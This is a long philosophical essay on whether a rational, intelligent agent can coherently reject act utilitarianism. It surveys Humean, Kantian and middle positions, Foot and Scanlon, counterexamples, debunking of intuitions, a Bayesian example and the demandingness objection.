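# Can a Highly Intelligent Agent Coherently Reject a Moral Theory?

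## What it is to reject a moral theory, and what "rational" means here

A moral theory is a set of general principles that says which acts are right or wrong, and why. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can understand such a theory, follow every argument for it, find nothing wrong with it, and still reject it without any failure of reason. This is part of an older, wider dispute about whether immorality is always irrational. Immanuel Kant and his followers are the best-known defenders of the view that it is, and David Hume and his followers of the view that it is not. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, notes that many people consider this one of the deepest questions in moral philosophy, and suggests that different senses of "irrational" should be distinguished. Different senses of "reject" and "reason" need to be distinguished too.

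Act utilitarianism is a convenient example because it is short. *Introduction to Utilitarianism* defines utilitarianism as the view that "one ought always to promote overall well-being", with nobody's well-being counting for more than anybody else's. Act utilitarians apply this to individual acts, so the right act in any situation is the one that produces the most well-being. Everyone's well-being counts, including that of nonhumans and of those who live far away or centuries from now.

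Now imagine an agent, the refuser, with a thousand pounds to spare. The money could pay for a holiday or for some strangers' medical treatment, and the treatment would produce far more welfare. The refuser accepts these facts. It can accurately state act utilitarianism and the best arguments for it, and it cannot name a flaw in any of them. It rejects the theory anyway and books the holiday.

### Disbelief, non-compliance and indifference

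The refuser might simply disbelieve act utilitarianism, thinking it false that the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare. Disbelief calls for reasons that bear on truth. Smith's *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism* describes the usual way of looking for such reasons in ethics, called reflective equilibrium. One starts from confident judgements about particular cases and principles that seem to justify them, extends the principles to new cases, and revises the judgements or the principles wherever they clash. Someone who had come to disbelieve act utilitarianism this way could normally point to a case where it gives the wrong verdict, but the refuser cannot. Even if its other moral beliefs fit together well, that would not help it much, since, as Smith warns, an agent that starts from bad enough premises can reach equilibrium without reaching knowledge.

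Alternatively, the refuser might believe the theory and decline to comply. It agrees that taking the holiday is wrong, and goes anyway. Evidence about whether act utilitarianism is true is then irrelevant, and the refuser needs a reason for acting. Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, gives an example of what that reason might be. Andrea is choosing between a distant private college and a local state university. The death of her younger sibling has devastated her parents, who badly need her at home, and she could help them with little sacrifice. But going away is important to her, simply for her own sake. Dorsey thinks that the moral considerations strongly favor staying and that Andrea is nevertheless justified in leaving. Whether or not he is right, Andrea's reason for leaving is no objection to any moral theory, because she could offer it while fully believing act utilitarianism.

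The refuser may also not care. It may grant that the theory is true in the way one grants that a move breaks the rules of a game one isn't playing. It is less clear what a reason for indifference would be. Smith discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's proposal that one can ask for reasons for any attitude that an ideally rational person would gain or lose depending on what that person judged the reasons to be. Scanlon counts desires among these attitudes, along with beliefs and intentions, so on his view it makes sense to ask whether there is reason to care about strangers. But indifference is the absence of an attitude, and nobody needs a special reason for each thing they don't care about. The critic therefore seems to have the burden of showing that there is a reason to care and that it applies to the refuser.

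People who disbelieve a moral claim can behave the same way as people who are indifferent to it. Worsnip describes Ben, who has a strong desire to avoid doing wrong, knows that eating meat contributes to animal suffering, sincerely believes that this suffering has little moral weight, and eats meat. Ben cares about morality, but if eating meat is in fact wrong, he disbelieves one of its demands. An amoralist, who appears to make moral judgements but is not moved by them, might also eat meat while agreeing that it is wrong. An argument that animal suffering matters could change Ben's behaviour, but the amoralist may already accept that argument and eat meat anyway.

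### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The claim that the refuser "has no reason" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three uses of "reason", and its example from Bernard Williams can illustrate all three. Sam orders a gin and tonic but gets a glass of petrol and ice. He mistakes it for his drink and lifts it to his mouth.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something, whether or not it moves anyone. If Sam is about to drink a glass of petrol that he believes is gin and tonic, the fact that it contains petrol is a normative reason for him to put it down, though he doesn't know it. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent takes to favour an act and acts on. Sam's motivating reason for drinking is that the glass contains gin and tonic, which is false. An explanatory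 reason explains why the agent acted, but it need not justify the act or be the agent's own reason for it. The fact that Sam believes the glass contains gin and tonic is an explanatory reason for his drinking.

Philosophers called perspectivists would object that Sam does have a normative reason to drink, because his belief is reasonable even though it is false. Their opponents reply that reasons depend only on the facts. This disagreement matters less for the refuser than for Sam, because the refuser already has all the relevant facts and arguments.

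Something presumably explains the refusal, perhaps the refuser's temperament or upbringing. The refuser may also have a motivating reason, such as the pleasure of a fortnight by the sea. The philosophical dispute is about normative reasons, that is, whether anything counts in favour of refusing and whether anything counts against it. These questions are separate, so an agent that can offer nothing in favour of its refusal does not thereby have a reason to accept the theory.

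### Structural and substantive rationality

Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own attitudes, such as having consistent beliefs and intending the means to one's ends. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has. Fogal's examples of substantive irrationality include believing that the moon is made of cheese and spending one's life memorising telephone numbers.

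An agent can be structurally rational without being substantively rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes Ali, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. If he resolves this inconsistency by concluding that he can fly, his beliefs become coherent, but his evidence still doesn't support believing that he is Superman or that he can fly.

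Examples in the other direction are more contentious. Suppose a woman has good evidence that she can get to the supermarket today only by bicycle, and her reasons permit her either to go or to stay at home. She intends to go and believes that she must cycle to get there, but does not intend to cycle. None of these three states goes against her reasons by itself, but together they are incoherent. Some philosophers reply that intending to go gives her a new reason to cycle, so she is failing to respond to a reason after all. Others think that the two kinds of rationality are fundamentally the same, or that only coherence should be called "rationality". Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, defend the distinction and argue that structural rationality is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

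The distinction affects what a critic of the refuser has to prove. People who disagree about which taxes are legitimate can still agree that someone is incoherent if they believe both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate. Likewise, a critic could show that the refuser is incoherent without first settling whether act utilitarianism is true. To argue that the refuser is substantively irrational, the critic needs a prior view about what reasons there are.

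Whether the refuser is incoherent depends on details that the story so far leaves open. Someone who expects her baseball team to win because she overrates the evidence is making a substantive mistake, but her attitudes do not clash. The same is true of a refuser that disbelieves act utilitarianism because it underrates the case for it. If the refuser believed that the arguments decisively support the theory and still did not believe the theory, its attitudes would clash, at least on the common view of such cases. But it could be unable to name a flaw in an argument without believing that the argument is decisive.

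Non-compliance works similarly. Most philosophers count it as structurally irrational to believe that one ought, all things considered, to do something without intending to do it (akrasia). But the refuser can believe that giving the money away is morally right without believing that it ought, all things considered, to give it away. It might not even believe that it has any reason to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), a person may fail to see any connection between what is right and what there is reason to do.

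Even an akratic refuser might be able to become coherent without handing over the money. On a "narrow-scope" reading of the rule against akrasia, if an agent believes that it ought to act, rationality requires it to intend to act. On a "wide-scope" reading, rationality requires only that the agent not believe that it ought to act while failing to intend to, so the refuser could also become coherent by dropping the belief. Defenders of the wide-scope reading cite cases such as that of Ava, an environmentalist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. They think it would not be irrational in any good sense for Ava to drop this belief instead of acting on it. Their opponents find it suspicious to abandon a belief about what one ought to do merely because one does not intend to do it.

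### Two views called internalism

Two different views, one about moral judgements and one about reasons, are called "internalism". Judgement internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act morally required is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Reasons internalism is the view that an agent has a reason to act in some way only if sound deliberation from its existing motives could motivate it to act that way. Reasons internalists deny that there are external reasons, which are reasons an agent would have whatever its motives.

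Suppose the refuser says that its holiday is wrong but feels no motivation to give the money away. A judgement internalist would conclude that it does not sincerely judge the holiday wrong. Perhaps it has not grasped the concept, or uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. If the refuser feels slightly motivated to give but prefers the beach, a judgement internalist can accept that its judgement is sincere, because contemporary versions of the view allow other desires to outweigh moral motivation. Many versions also allow depression or weakness of will to remove the motivation altogether. Judgement internalists rule out a psychologically sound agent that sincerely judges its holiday wrong and feels no motivation at all. They need not take a view on whether the refuser has a reason to give.

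A reasons internalist would say that the refuser has a reason to give if and only if sound deliberation could lead it from its existing motives to giving. A slight concern for sick people might be enough, even if the refuser feels no pull to give at present. This test doesn't determine whether the refuser's moral judgement is sincere. A philosopher can consistently accept reasons internalism and reject judgement internalism, holding that an unmoved refuser really does judge its holiday wrong but has no reason to stay at home.

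### Versions of moral rationalism

Moral rationalism is the view that moral requirements necessarily give everyone they bind a reason to comply. Some writers, confusingly, also call this "reasons internalism". The weakest version, which Dorsey calls Authority, is that there is always some reason to do what morality requires, though self-interest could outweigh that reason every time. A stronger version is that there is always a decisive reason to comply, one that outweighs all opposing reasons. Stronger versions are also stated as the claim that failing to comply is irrational. Dorsey treats these two claims as one, which he calls Supremacy. He places a third view, Permission, between Authority and Supremacy. It holds that an agent is always rationally justified in complying but may sometimes also be justified in not complying.

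Worsnip distinguishes claims about reasons from claims about rationality, because ignoring a decisive reason is a substantive failure but need not be a structural one. He also limits the claim that immorality is irrational to "gross" immorality, where the moral considerations are strong enough to outweigh everything else, and excludes cases where the agent is ignorant through no fault of their own. For example, a diner who could not have known that the fish contained salmonella was not irrational to eat it.

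If act utilitarianism is true, these versions have different implications for the thousand pounds. According to Authority, the refuser has a reason to give the money away but might have a better reason to go on holiday. According to Permission, giving the money away would be justified, and going on holiday might be too. According to Supremacy, going on holiday is irrational. If act utilitarianism is false, none of these versions bears directly on the holiday, because they concern what morality actually requires, and a false theory does not determine that.

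Whether the strong versions look plausible depends partly on how one thinks moral requirements arise. Smith imagines meeting someone struggling with parcels while he is on his way to catch a train to a play he has always wanted to see. On his account, an act is morally forbidden only if the moral reasons against it outweigh all the reasons for it, so he may walk on if the reason to help does not outweigh the reason to see the play. Competing reasons therefore cannot outweigh a moral requirement, because if they outweighed the moral reasons, there would be no requirement. Act utilitarians cannot say this so easily, because they count the pleasure of the play as one more quantity of welfare and require whichever act has the largest total, whatever else the traveller has at stake. An act utilitarian who wants to defend Supremacy has to argue separately that the largest total always provides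 the weightiest reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), an entry on internal and external reasons, explains that moral rationalism also conflicts with the simplest kind of reasons internalism. This internalism holds that an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of the agent's desires. Moral rationalism holds that an act is wrong for someone only if that person has a reason not to do it. Together they imply that whether an act is wrong for someone depends on what that person desires. Yet most people think that some acts, such as ordering a genocide, are wrong for anyone, whatever they desire. At least one of these three claims must be false. Some philosophers accept that morality varies with desire or that all moral claims are false. Others, such as Philippa Foot in 1972, accept that an act can be wrong for someone who has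 no reason to avoid it, and many deny that reasons depend on desires. Versions of internalism that appeal to what an agent would want after ideal deliberation avoid the conflict only if every agent would arrive at the same motives, wherever it started.

### Intelligence and the three positions

Intelligence, understood as skill at reaching goals and finding truths, is distinct from both kinds of rationality. A brilliant surgeon may intend to quit smoking and know that this requires throwing away her cigarettes, yet not intend to throw them away. A much less capable person with simple plans may have no such conflict. Intelligence is harder to separate from substantive rationality, because finding truths consists partly in responding well to evidence. If there are truths about right and wrong, a more intelligent agent might be better placed to find them, though skill at reaching goals alone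 gives no reason to expect this. Worsnip imagines Villanelle, the assassin in the television series *Killing Eve*, intending to kill a woman in the most violent way possible and believing that this requires a cleaver. If she intends to use the cleaver, her means fit her end, but Worsnip still regards the end as unreasonable.

Philosophers in Hume's tradition hold that rejecting morality can be fully rational, because what an agent has reason to do depends on what it cares about. Those in Kant's tradition hold that it is incoherent, because reasoning about what to do already commits an agent to moral requirements. Worsnip and others who take a middle position hold that an agent can coherently reject a moral requirement and still be mistaken, because it fails to respond to reasons that apply to it whatever it cares about.

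## Which considerations count as reasons to think a moral theory false

A reason to disbelieve act utilitarianism has to bear on whether the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being. The refuser cannot offer such a reason, but critics of the theory have offered many. Some point to cases where they think it gives the wrong verdict, and others to the sacrifices it requires. Philosophers disagree about how much some of these considerations count against the theory, and about whether others count at all.

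### Contradictions and counterexamples

A contradiction is the most decisive flaw a theory can have. Zhao explains in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that reality contains no contradictions, so an inconsistent theory cannot match it. Suppose a theory consists of two exceptionless rules, one requiring people to keep their promises and the other requiring them to rescue anyone they see drowning. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at noon, and passes a drowning child on the way, is then both required and forbidden to stop, so at least one of the rules must be false. The theorist can often fix this easily by adding an exception or ranking one rule above the other. Act utilitarianism has only one basic rule, which Zhao considers a good reason to expect it to be consistent.

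Counterexamples are more common. In a standard one, five patients will each die without a new organ, and a healthy visitor to the hospital is a match for all of them. The surgeon could secretly kill the visitor and save the five. If nothing else is at stake, this produces more well-being than letting the five die, so act utilitarianism requires it. Most people think it would be wrong. *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer 2005) sets out the form of the argument: if the theory is true, one should do a certain act in a certain situation; that act would be wrong; so the theory is false. The argument is valid, so a utilitarian has to deny one of the premises.

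Some utilitarians deny that their theory requires the killing, because the truth might come out and frightened people would then stay away from hospitals. J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian, considers a reply of this kind in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973, with Bernard Williams). He discusses H. J. McCloskey's case of a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. Smart concedes that the reply fails, because McCloskey can add that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. It doesn't help to say that such cases never happen, because the theory also applies to merely possible ones. Smart therefore accepts that the sheriff ought to frame the man. He protests when McCloskey calls him "happy" to accept this, but he finds the alternative unpalatable too, since it means choosing hundreds of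 painful deaths over one.

### Missing explanations and better rivals

A theory might give an acceptable verdict on a case and still fail to explain why the decision is difficult. Williams describes a botanist who wanders into a village where gunmen are about to shoot twenty innocent people. They will spare nineteen if he shoots the twentieth himself. Williams objects that utilitarianism cannot explain why the choice is difficult, since one death is plainly better than twenty. As Singer notes, he does not say that shooting would necessarily be wrong. A utilitarian might reply that the choice is difficult because decent people find killing hard, and that it is good that they do. This explains why the botanist hesitates, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks he has good reason to hesitate.

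The existence of a better theory is also a reason to reject a worse one. Zhao explains why simplicity might make a theory better, using an analogy with two students who hand in identical essays. They probably wrote the essay together, because writing it separately would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the moral case, many kinds of act seem wrong, such as injuring people, breaking promises and repaying kindness with neglect. Pluralists such as W. D. Ross explain their wrongness by separate duties with no deeper principle behind them. Others explain it by a single feature the acts share, such as typically causing suffering.

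If there are *n* kinds of act, and each could be right or wrong independently of the rest, as pluralism holds, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of moral facts. If a single feature settles every case, and there are *m* features that might be the one, there are only *m* possible patterns. With ten kinds of act and twenty candidate features, and if all the patterns each hypothesis allows are equally likely, the actual pattern has a probability of 1 in 1,024 if pluralism is true and 1 in 20 if there is a single principle. Someone who began by thinking pluralism ten times as likely should end up thinking the single principle about five times as likely. A pluralist could reply that the patterns are not equally likely, because even if our duties are separate, the probability that injuring people is fine was never as high as one half.

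This argument favours act utilitarianism over Ross's pluralism, but not over every rival. Kantian ethics also has a single basic principle, so if it gives a more plausible verdict about the surgeon, a utilitarian cannot defend the less plausible verdict by appealing to simplicity. Zhao also points out that the argument requires moral realism, which he defines broadly as the view that there are moral truths, in a demanding sense of "truth", whether or not they depend on human minds. If there are no such truths, a simple theory is no more likely than a complicated one to match them.

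### Self-defeat

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether self-defeat counts against a moral theory. Act utilitarianism might defeat itself indirectly, because people who always tried to produce the most well-being might produce less of it than people with ordinary affections. Those who give up their friends for a cause, for example, tend to burn out. Smart allows that a utilitarian might prefer to be someone who could not bring himself to frame an innocent man, since anyone tough enough to do it would be dangerous on other occasions. A theory could even be "self-effacing", meaning that by its own standards everyone ought to believe some other theory. Parfit did not think this would show the theory to be false. Act utilitarianism is a claim about which acts are right, and a claim can be true even if believing it has bad effects.

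Parfit was more troubled by cases where people successfully follow a theory and thereby frustrate the aims it gives them. He argued that this happens with common-sense morality, under which parents should give priority to their own children. Suppose two parents can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater harm. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm, although each parent has done what common-sense morality requires. Parfit concluded that common-sense morality needs revision. Act utilitarianism largely avoids this problem because it gives both parents the same aim.

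### Reflective equilibrium

If act utilitarianism is simple but its verdict about the surgeon seems wrong, someone has to weigh its simplicity against that verdict. Most moral philosophers do this by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other. John Rawls, who named the method, thought it should start only from "considered" judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person makes such a judgement when reasonably well informed, neither scared nor upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also excluded judgements that people make hesitantly. Critics reply that a hesitant judgement can be a good one. For example, a man with far-right convictions may feel only a faint attraction to equality, which Rawls's restriction would exclude while keeping his convictions.

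In narrow reflective equilibrium, one looks for principles that fit one's initial judgements and changes those judgements only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, one considers as many rival principles and arguments as possible, along with relevant theories from psychology and other fields, and may revise any judgement. Someone using the wide method could therefore reject act utilitarianism because it implies that the surgeon should kill the visitor, or could become convinced that the surgeon should do so. Michael DePaul compares the most drastic changes to a moral conversion.

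Richard Brandt raised Smith's worry about bad premises in 1979. He complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people start out confident in are credible. Someone who began with a firm conviction that random killing is a duty might still hold it after reaching reflective equilibrium. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism might also follow scientific procedure and reach unreasonable conclusions. T. M. Scanlon adds that we can accept that a person has searched conscientiously for reflective equilibrium without accepting that the resulting principles are justified. We can still ask where that person's reasoning diverged from ours, and who made the better choice at that point.

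### The case against trusting intuitions

Some utilitarians think that judgements about cases like the surgeon's deserve little trust. Smart admits that his theory conflicts with ordinary moral opinion, but for a long time his response was "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He suggested that anti-utilitarian feelings come from childhood conditioning, and that we should test our feelings about particular cases against general principles, not the other way round. When he first published his essay in 1961, he thought that anyone who rejected utilitarianism must be hard-hearted, confused, unthinkingly traditional or religious. By 1973 he was less sure. He saw that approval of the utilitarian principle might also come from conditioning, and McCloskey's sheriff case gave him some sympathy for testing principles against cases. He also suspected that no possible ethical theory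 would fit all of one person's attitudes.

Singer offers a more specific reason for distrust, which philosophers call a debunking explanation. It explains why people have an intuition without assuming that the intuition is true. Most people think that one may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Joshua Greene and his colleagues at Princeton scanned people's brains as they considered such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close-up and personal. Singer suggests that because our ancestors could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, humans evolved strong emotional responses to that sort of violence and none to throwing switches. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. He also says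 that the scans alone cannot prove any moral view right or wrong, and that Greene's results, which were preliminary in 2005, needed confirmation.

This explanation may not cover every case. The surgeon kills the visitor at close range, with a scalpel, but McCloskey's sheriff could leave the killing to a court and an executioner. If people condemn the sheriff as firmly as the surgeon, closeness cannot be the whole explanation.

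Debunking may also go too far, because utilitarians rely on intuitions too, such as the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. Singer replies that the impartial concern behind this intuition is probably not a product of evolution, since natural selection favoured concern for relatives and allies, not for strangers in general. He thinks the intuition may be a rational one, like Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. But he admits that it is hard even to specify what a rational basis for a moral judgement would be. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium against Singer, partly by examining the method Singer uses in his own *Practical Ethics*.

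Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can also accept Singer's explanation and revise their judgements accordingly. Singer doesn't object to that, but he thinks it makes the method "close to vacuous", since its users can adopt any argument they like. Scanlon agrees that the method is very permissive but denies that it is empty, because it rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgements is secure or that another should be ignored. On this view, Singer's proposal to set aside intuitions about cases needs a supporting argument, like any other proposal.

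### A numerical example

Bayes' theorem shows how much difference a debunking explanation can make. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, meaning that it is 60% confident that the theory is true. It then considers the surgeon, and the killing seems wrong. Suppose the probability that the killing would seem wrong is 0.3 if the theory is true, since moral intuitions can mislead, and 0.9 if the theory is false. The agent's new credence is:

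(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.54 = 1/3

Because of one intuition, the agent now thinks the theory is probably false, when it previously thought it was probably true. But the intuition has not refuted the theory, because the agent knows only that the killing seems wrong. If the agent were certain that the killing *is* wrong, its credence in the theory would fall to zero, since act utilitarianism implies that the killing is right.

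Now suppose the agent becomes convinced that evolution would have made the killing seem wrong with probability 0.9 whether or not the theory is true. Its credence is then (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9), which is 0.6 again. The debunking explanation cancels the evidence against the theory without providing any evidence for it. If the agent gives the explanation only a 50% chance of being correct, the probability that the killing would seem wrong if the theory is true is 0.6, halfway between 0.3 and 0.9. The agent's credence in the theory is then 0.5.

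The agent should repeat the first calculation only for counterexamples that provide independent evidence. If the sheriff's act also seems wrong, and this is independent evidence with the same probabilities, the agent's credence falls from 1/3 to 1/7. But if both intuitions come from a single aversion to killing the innocent, the second adds little evidence.

The example assumes that moral intuitions are evidence, so that an act is more likely to seem wrong if it is wrong. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, argues that this is the wrong model for ethics. Paw-prints are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they are not the reason why it is there. If someone says that it would be wrong to tell Jones a story because it would hurt her feelings, the hurt is the reason why telling it would be wrong. Makin thinks that we support moral claims with this second kind of reason,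 and that evidence is appropriate where the facts could causally affect us, as they do with raccoons. He argues that since moral facts don't cause our intuitions, anyone who treats intuitions as evidence will have no defence against debunking and will lose all moral knowledge. He concludes that people are generally right to reject a principle that conflicts with a strongly held verdict about a case. Singer agrees that debunking seriously threatens intuitions treated as evidence, but he would give up the verdict about the surgeon, while Makin would give up the principle.

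### Demandingness

Act utilitarianism would require the refuser to give away its thousand pounds, and then the next thousand, for as long as the money would do more good elsewhere. Many critics think a true moral theory could not demand so much. Philosophers usually direct this demandingness objection at consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* gives the example of Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and made between 13 and 19 journeys back to Maryland to rescue other enslaved people, at enormous risk to herself. She might have saved a few more if she had chosen people who were easier to reach instead of those in areas where she had family. If an act is wrong whenever another would have done more good, Tubman acted wrongly. Calling her selfish on these grounds would be outrageous. Consequentialists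 can reply that blaming Tubman would do harm, so by their own theory they should praise her. They can also reply that the demands are so heavy only because the world contains so much preventable suffering.

Sobel distinguishes a modest version of the demandingness objection from an ambitious one. In the modest version, the intuition that Tubman did nothing wrong is some evidence against the theory, just as the intuition about the surgeon is. In the ambitious version, the theory's fundamental flaw is the excessive burden it places on the agent. Sobel's earlier paper, *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, argues that the ambitious version assumes what it should prove.

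In Sobel's example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets the other. Consequentialism requires Joe to donate, and the critic objects that this is too demanding. But a theory that permits Joe to keep both kidneys allows Sally to die, which is a larger loss. If only the size of the loss mattered, Sally would have the stronger complaint. The critic must therefore think that losses a theory requires people to bear count for more than losses it allows to befall them. No consequentialist accepts this, so the critic has already rejected consequentialism before objecting that it is too demanding. Sobel allows that there may be such a moral difference, or a related one between causing harm and allowing it. If so, he thinks, that difference is the real reason to reject consequentialism, and the critic has to defend it separately.

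Several philosophers have tried to rescue the demandingness objection. Woollard's *Dimensions of Demandingness* concedes that critics distinguish between kinds of cost and explains these distinctions by separating several dimensions of the objection. McElwee's *Demandingness Objections in Ethics* describes a pure version, in which no opposing consideration outweighs the moral case for an act, but the act is still not obligatory because its cost to the agent is too high. York, writing in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), argues against versions that set a fixed limit on acceptable costs. In his example, villagers take turns keeping watch at night, and each has agreed to blow a horn if attackers come, although the sound will draw the attackers to the guard. A guard who sees attackers must blow the horn even if she will probably die as a result, so common-sense morality can also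 be extremely demanding. York concludes that critics should instead argue that a theory does not give people good enough reasons to bear the costs it imposes. That argument requires an account of which reasons are good enough, so cost alone cannot show that a theory is false.

Even the modest version depends on the reliability of the intuition. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues that the causes of our intuitions about demandingness are unreliable. Sobel mentions, but does not rely on, the possibility that well-off people find demands for generosity excessive because they would have to pay.

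### Reasons of the wrong kind

Suppose a millionaire offers the refuser a fortune to stop believing act utilitarianism. The refuser might have a good reason to try, but the offer is no evidence against the theory, because the millionaire is equally likely to make it whether the theory is true or false. In the Bayesian example, the agent's credence would stay at 0.6. Philosophers call the offer a reason of the wrong kind for disbelief, because it favours disbelieving the theory without bearing on whether the theory is false. A few philosophers think that practical benefits can be genuine reasons for belief, but they need not think that a bribe makes a theory less likely to be true.

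Dislike is harder to classify because it can resemble an intuition. Someone who recoils from the surgeon's act may be having an intuition that it is wrong, which is evidence against the theory if intuitions are evidence. But finding utilitarians smug, or wishing that morality involved less calculation, is only dislike. One test is whether the feeling would be less likely if the theory were true. A theory's failure to motivate people who understand it counts against it only if moral truths must be able to motivate them.

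The refuser is most likely thinking of what it would have to give up, since complying with act utilitarianism would mean losing a holiday. But on other subjects, people rarely treat a burden on themselves as evidence against a claim. A patient who is told she needs a painful operation does not conclude from the pain that the diagnosis is wrong. *Care and demandingness*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, uses this contrast to cast doubt on demandingness objections in general. It argues that the more morality resembles caring about things, the less reason there is to expect a guarantee that it won't require too much. Someone who does expect such a guarantee still has to claim that morality never requires certain kinds of sacrifice from *anyone*, whereas the refuser's objection is only about its own holiday. Rawls would also exclude any judgement made with that holiday at stake, because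 the refuser stands to gain from the answer.

### Reasonable rejection

In Scanlon's own moral theory, the contractualism of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), burdens on people do help to determine what is wrong. As Zhao summarises the theory, an act is wrong if and only if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, one compares the burdens it would impose on people in that person's position with the burdens that the alternatives would impose on others. Scanlon compares burdens one person at a time and does not add them up.

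In York's example, a man gives up his life so that everyone else in the world can have a free latte, which most people would consider too much to ask. With enough coffee drinkers, the total gain in well-being could exceed the man's loss, and act utilitarianism would then require the sacrifice. On Scanlon's account, the man could reasonably reject a principle that required it, because nobody who goes without a latte has a complaint nearly as serious as his. The surgeon case is less straightforward, since each of the five patients faces death just as the visitor does. Scanlon can add that well-being is not the only thing that counts, because people also have reason to want control over their own bodies.

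Rejecting a principle in this sense is different from disbelieving a theory. The man who objects to dying for the lattes is objecting to a rule for people to live by, and his burden is relevant because contractualists think such burdens partly determine which acts are wrong. If contractualism is true, his burden therefore helps to show that act utilitarianism is false. But if a critic points out only that the man would lose his life, a utilitarian will reply that the calculation already includes this loss. The critic first has to give the utilitarian a reason to accept contractualism. Sally's complaint also applies here, because a principle that permits Joe to keep both kidneys burdens her more than donating would burden him. A contractualist who wants to spare Joe needs some further reason, as Sobel would predict.

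Scanlon distinguishes "reasonable" from "rational" by imagining a negotiation over water rights in which one irritable landowner already controls most of the supply. It would be reasonable for his neighbours to insist on a guaranteed minimum, because they need water and he could easily spare it. But insisting might not be rational, because he could lose his temper and leave almost everyone worse off. What is rational for the landowner, in the usual sense, depends on his aims, and he may have no use for his neighbours' cooperation. He would still be unreasonable to reject the minimum, because what is reasonable depends on the aim of finding principles that others who share that aim could not reasonably reject.

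The refuser has a weak case by that standard. Scanlon thinks it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when you could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice, because nobody could reasonably reject a principle that requires such help. If the strangers are seriously ill, losing a holiday is a small burden compared with theirs, so the refuser would be unreasonable to reject a principle that required it to pay for their treatment. Whether it would also be irrational, in the usual sense of the word, depends on what it wants.

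## The view that a rational agent may reject morality because reasons depend on what it cares about

David Hume thought that no preference is contrary to reason in itself, so an agent could refuse to act morally without any failure of reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason discovers what is true or false, and that a desire is neither, because it does not represent anything. He thought people could properly call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as a fear of ghosts does, or when a person chooses means that will not achieve the desired end. Even then, he thought, the mistake is strictly in the belief. He concluded that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without going against reason.

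The refuser makes neither mistake, since it knows what its thousand pounds would do for the strangers, and booking a holiday is an effective way to get one. By Hume's standard, its preference for the holiday is therefore not contrary to reason. Hume did not think this made such preferences admirable. He traced moral judgement to sentiment, especially sympathy, so he would say that an agent unmoved by the strangers' illness lacks a feeling rather than the ability to reason.

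Hume also argued that morality cannot come from reason alone, since moral opinions move people to act and reason alone never does. Unlike his claim about preferences, this argument depends on a close connection between moral judgement and motivation, which many philosophers reject. In the 1970s, Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams each defended a version of the claim about preferences without relying on Hume's theory of the mind.

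### Foot on morality and etiquette

Kant distinguished hypothetical from categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative applies to people because they want something or because it is in their interest, while a categorical imperative applies to them whatever they want. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he isn't going where we thought, we withdraw the advice. But we don't withdraw a moral judgement when we learn that the person doesn't care about morality. This seems to show that Kant was right to call moral requirements categorical.

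In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot replied that rules of etiquette are categorical in the same way. For example, the rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to those who think it is nonsense. Yet few people believe that etiquette gives those who don't care about it a reason to follow it. A requirement can therefore apply to someone without giving that person a reason to comply.

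Those who think that morality differs from etiquette have to explain why, and Foot thought nobody had. Kantians say that morality is inescapable, or that we "have to" do what it requires. But etiquette is also inescapable in the sense that its rules apply even to people who don't care about them. She suspected that the extra force people find in morality is a feeling left by strict moral teaching. People can feel bound to obey when nothing binds them, just as they can feel that they are falling when they aren't moving downwards.

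She concluded that someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, since in her view people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes. If act utilitarianism is true, she could agree that the refuser's holiday is wrong, but she would deny that this alone gives him a reason to stay at home.

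Many readers feared that this would destroy morality, because a truly moral person supposedly does what is right out of duty. Foot answered that a charitable person wants other people to be well and does not need a duty to want it. During the siege of Leningrad, the city's defence against the Germans depended only on the loyalty that its citizens happened to feel, and they did not despair at the thought. She suggested that moral people might see themselves as volunteers fighting for liberty and justice.

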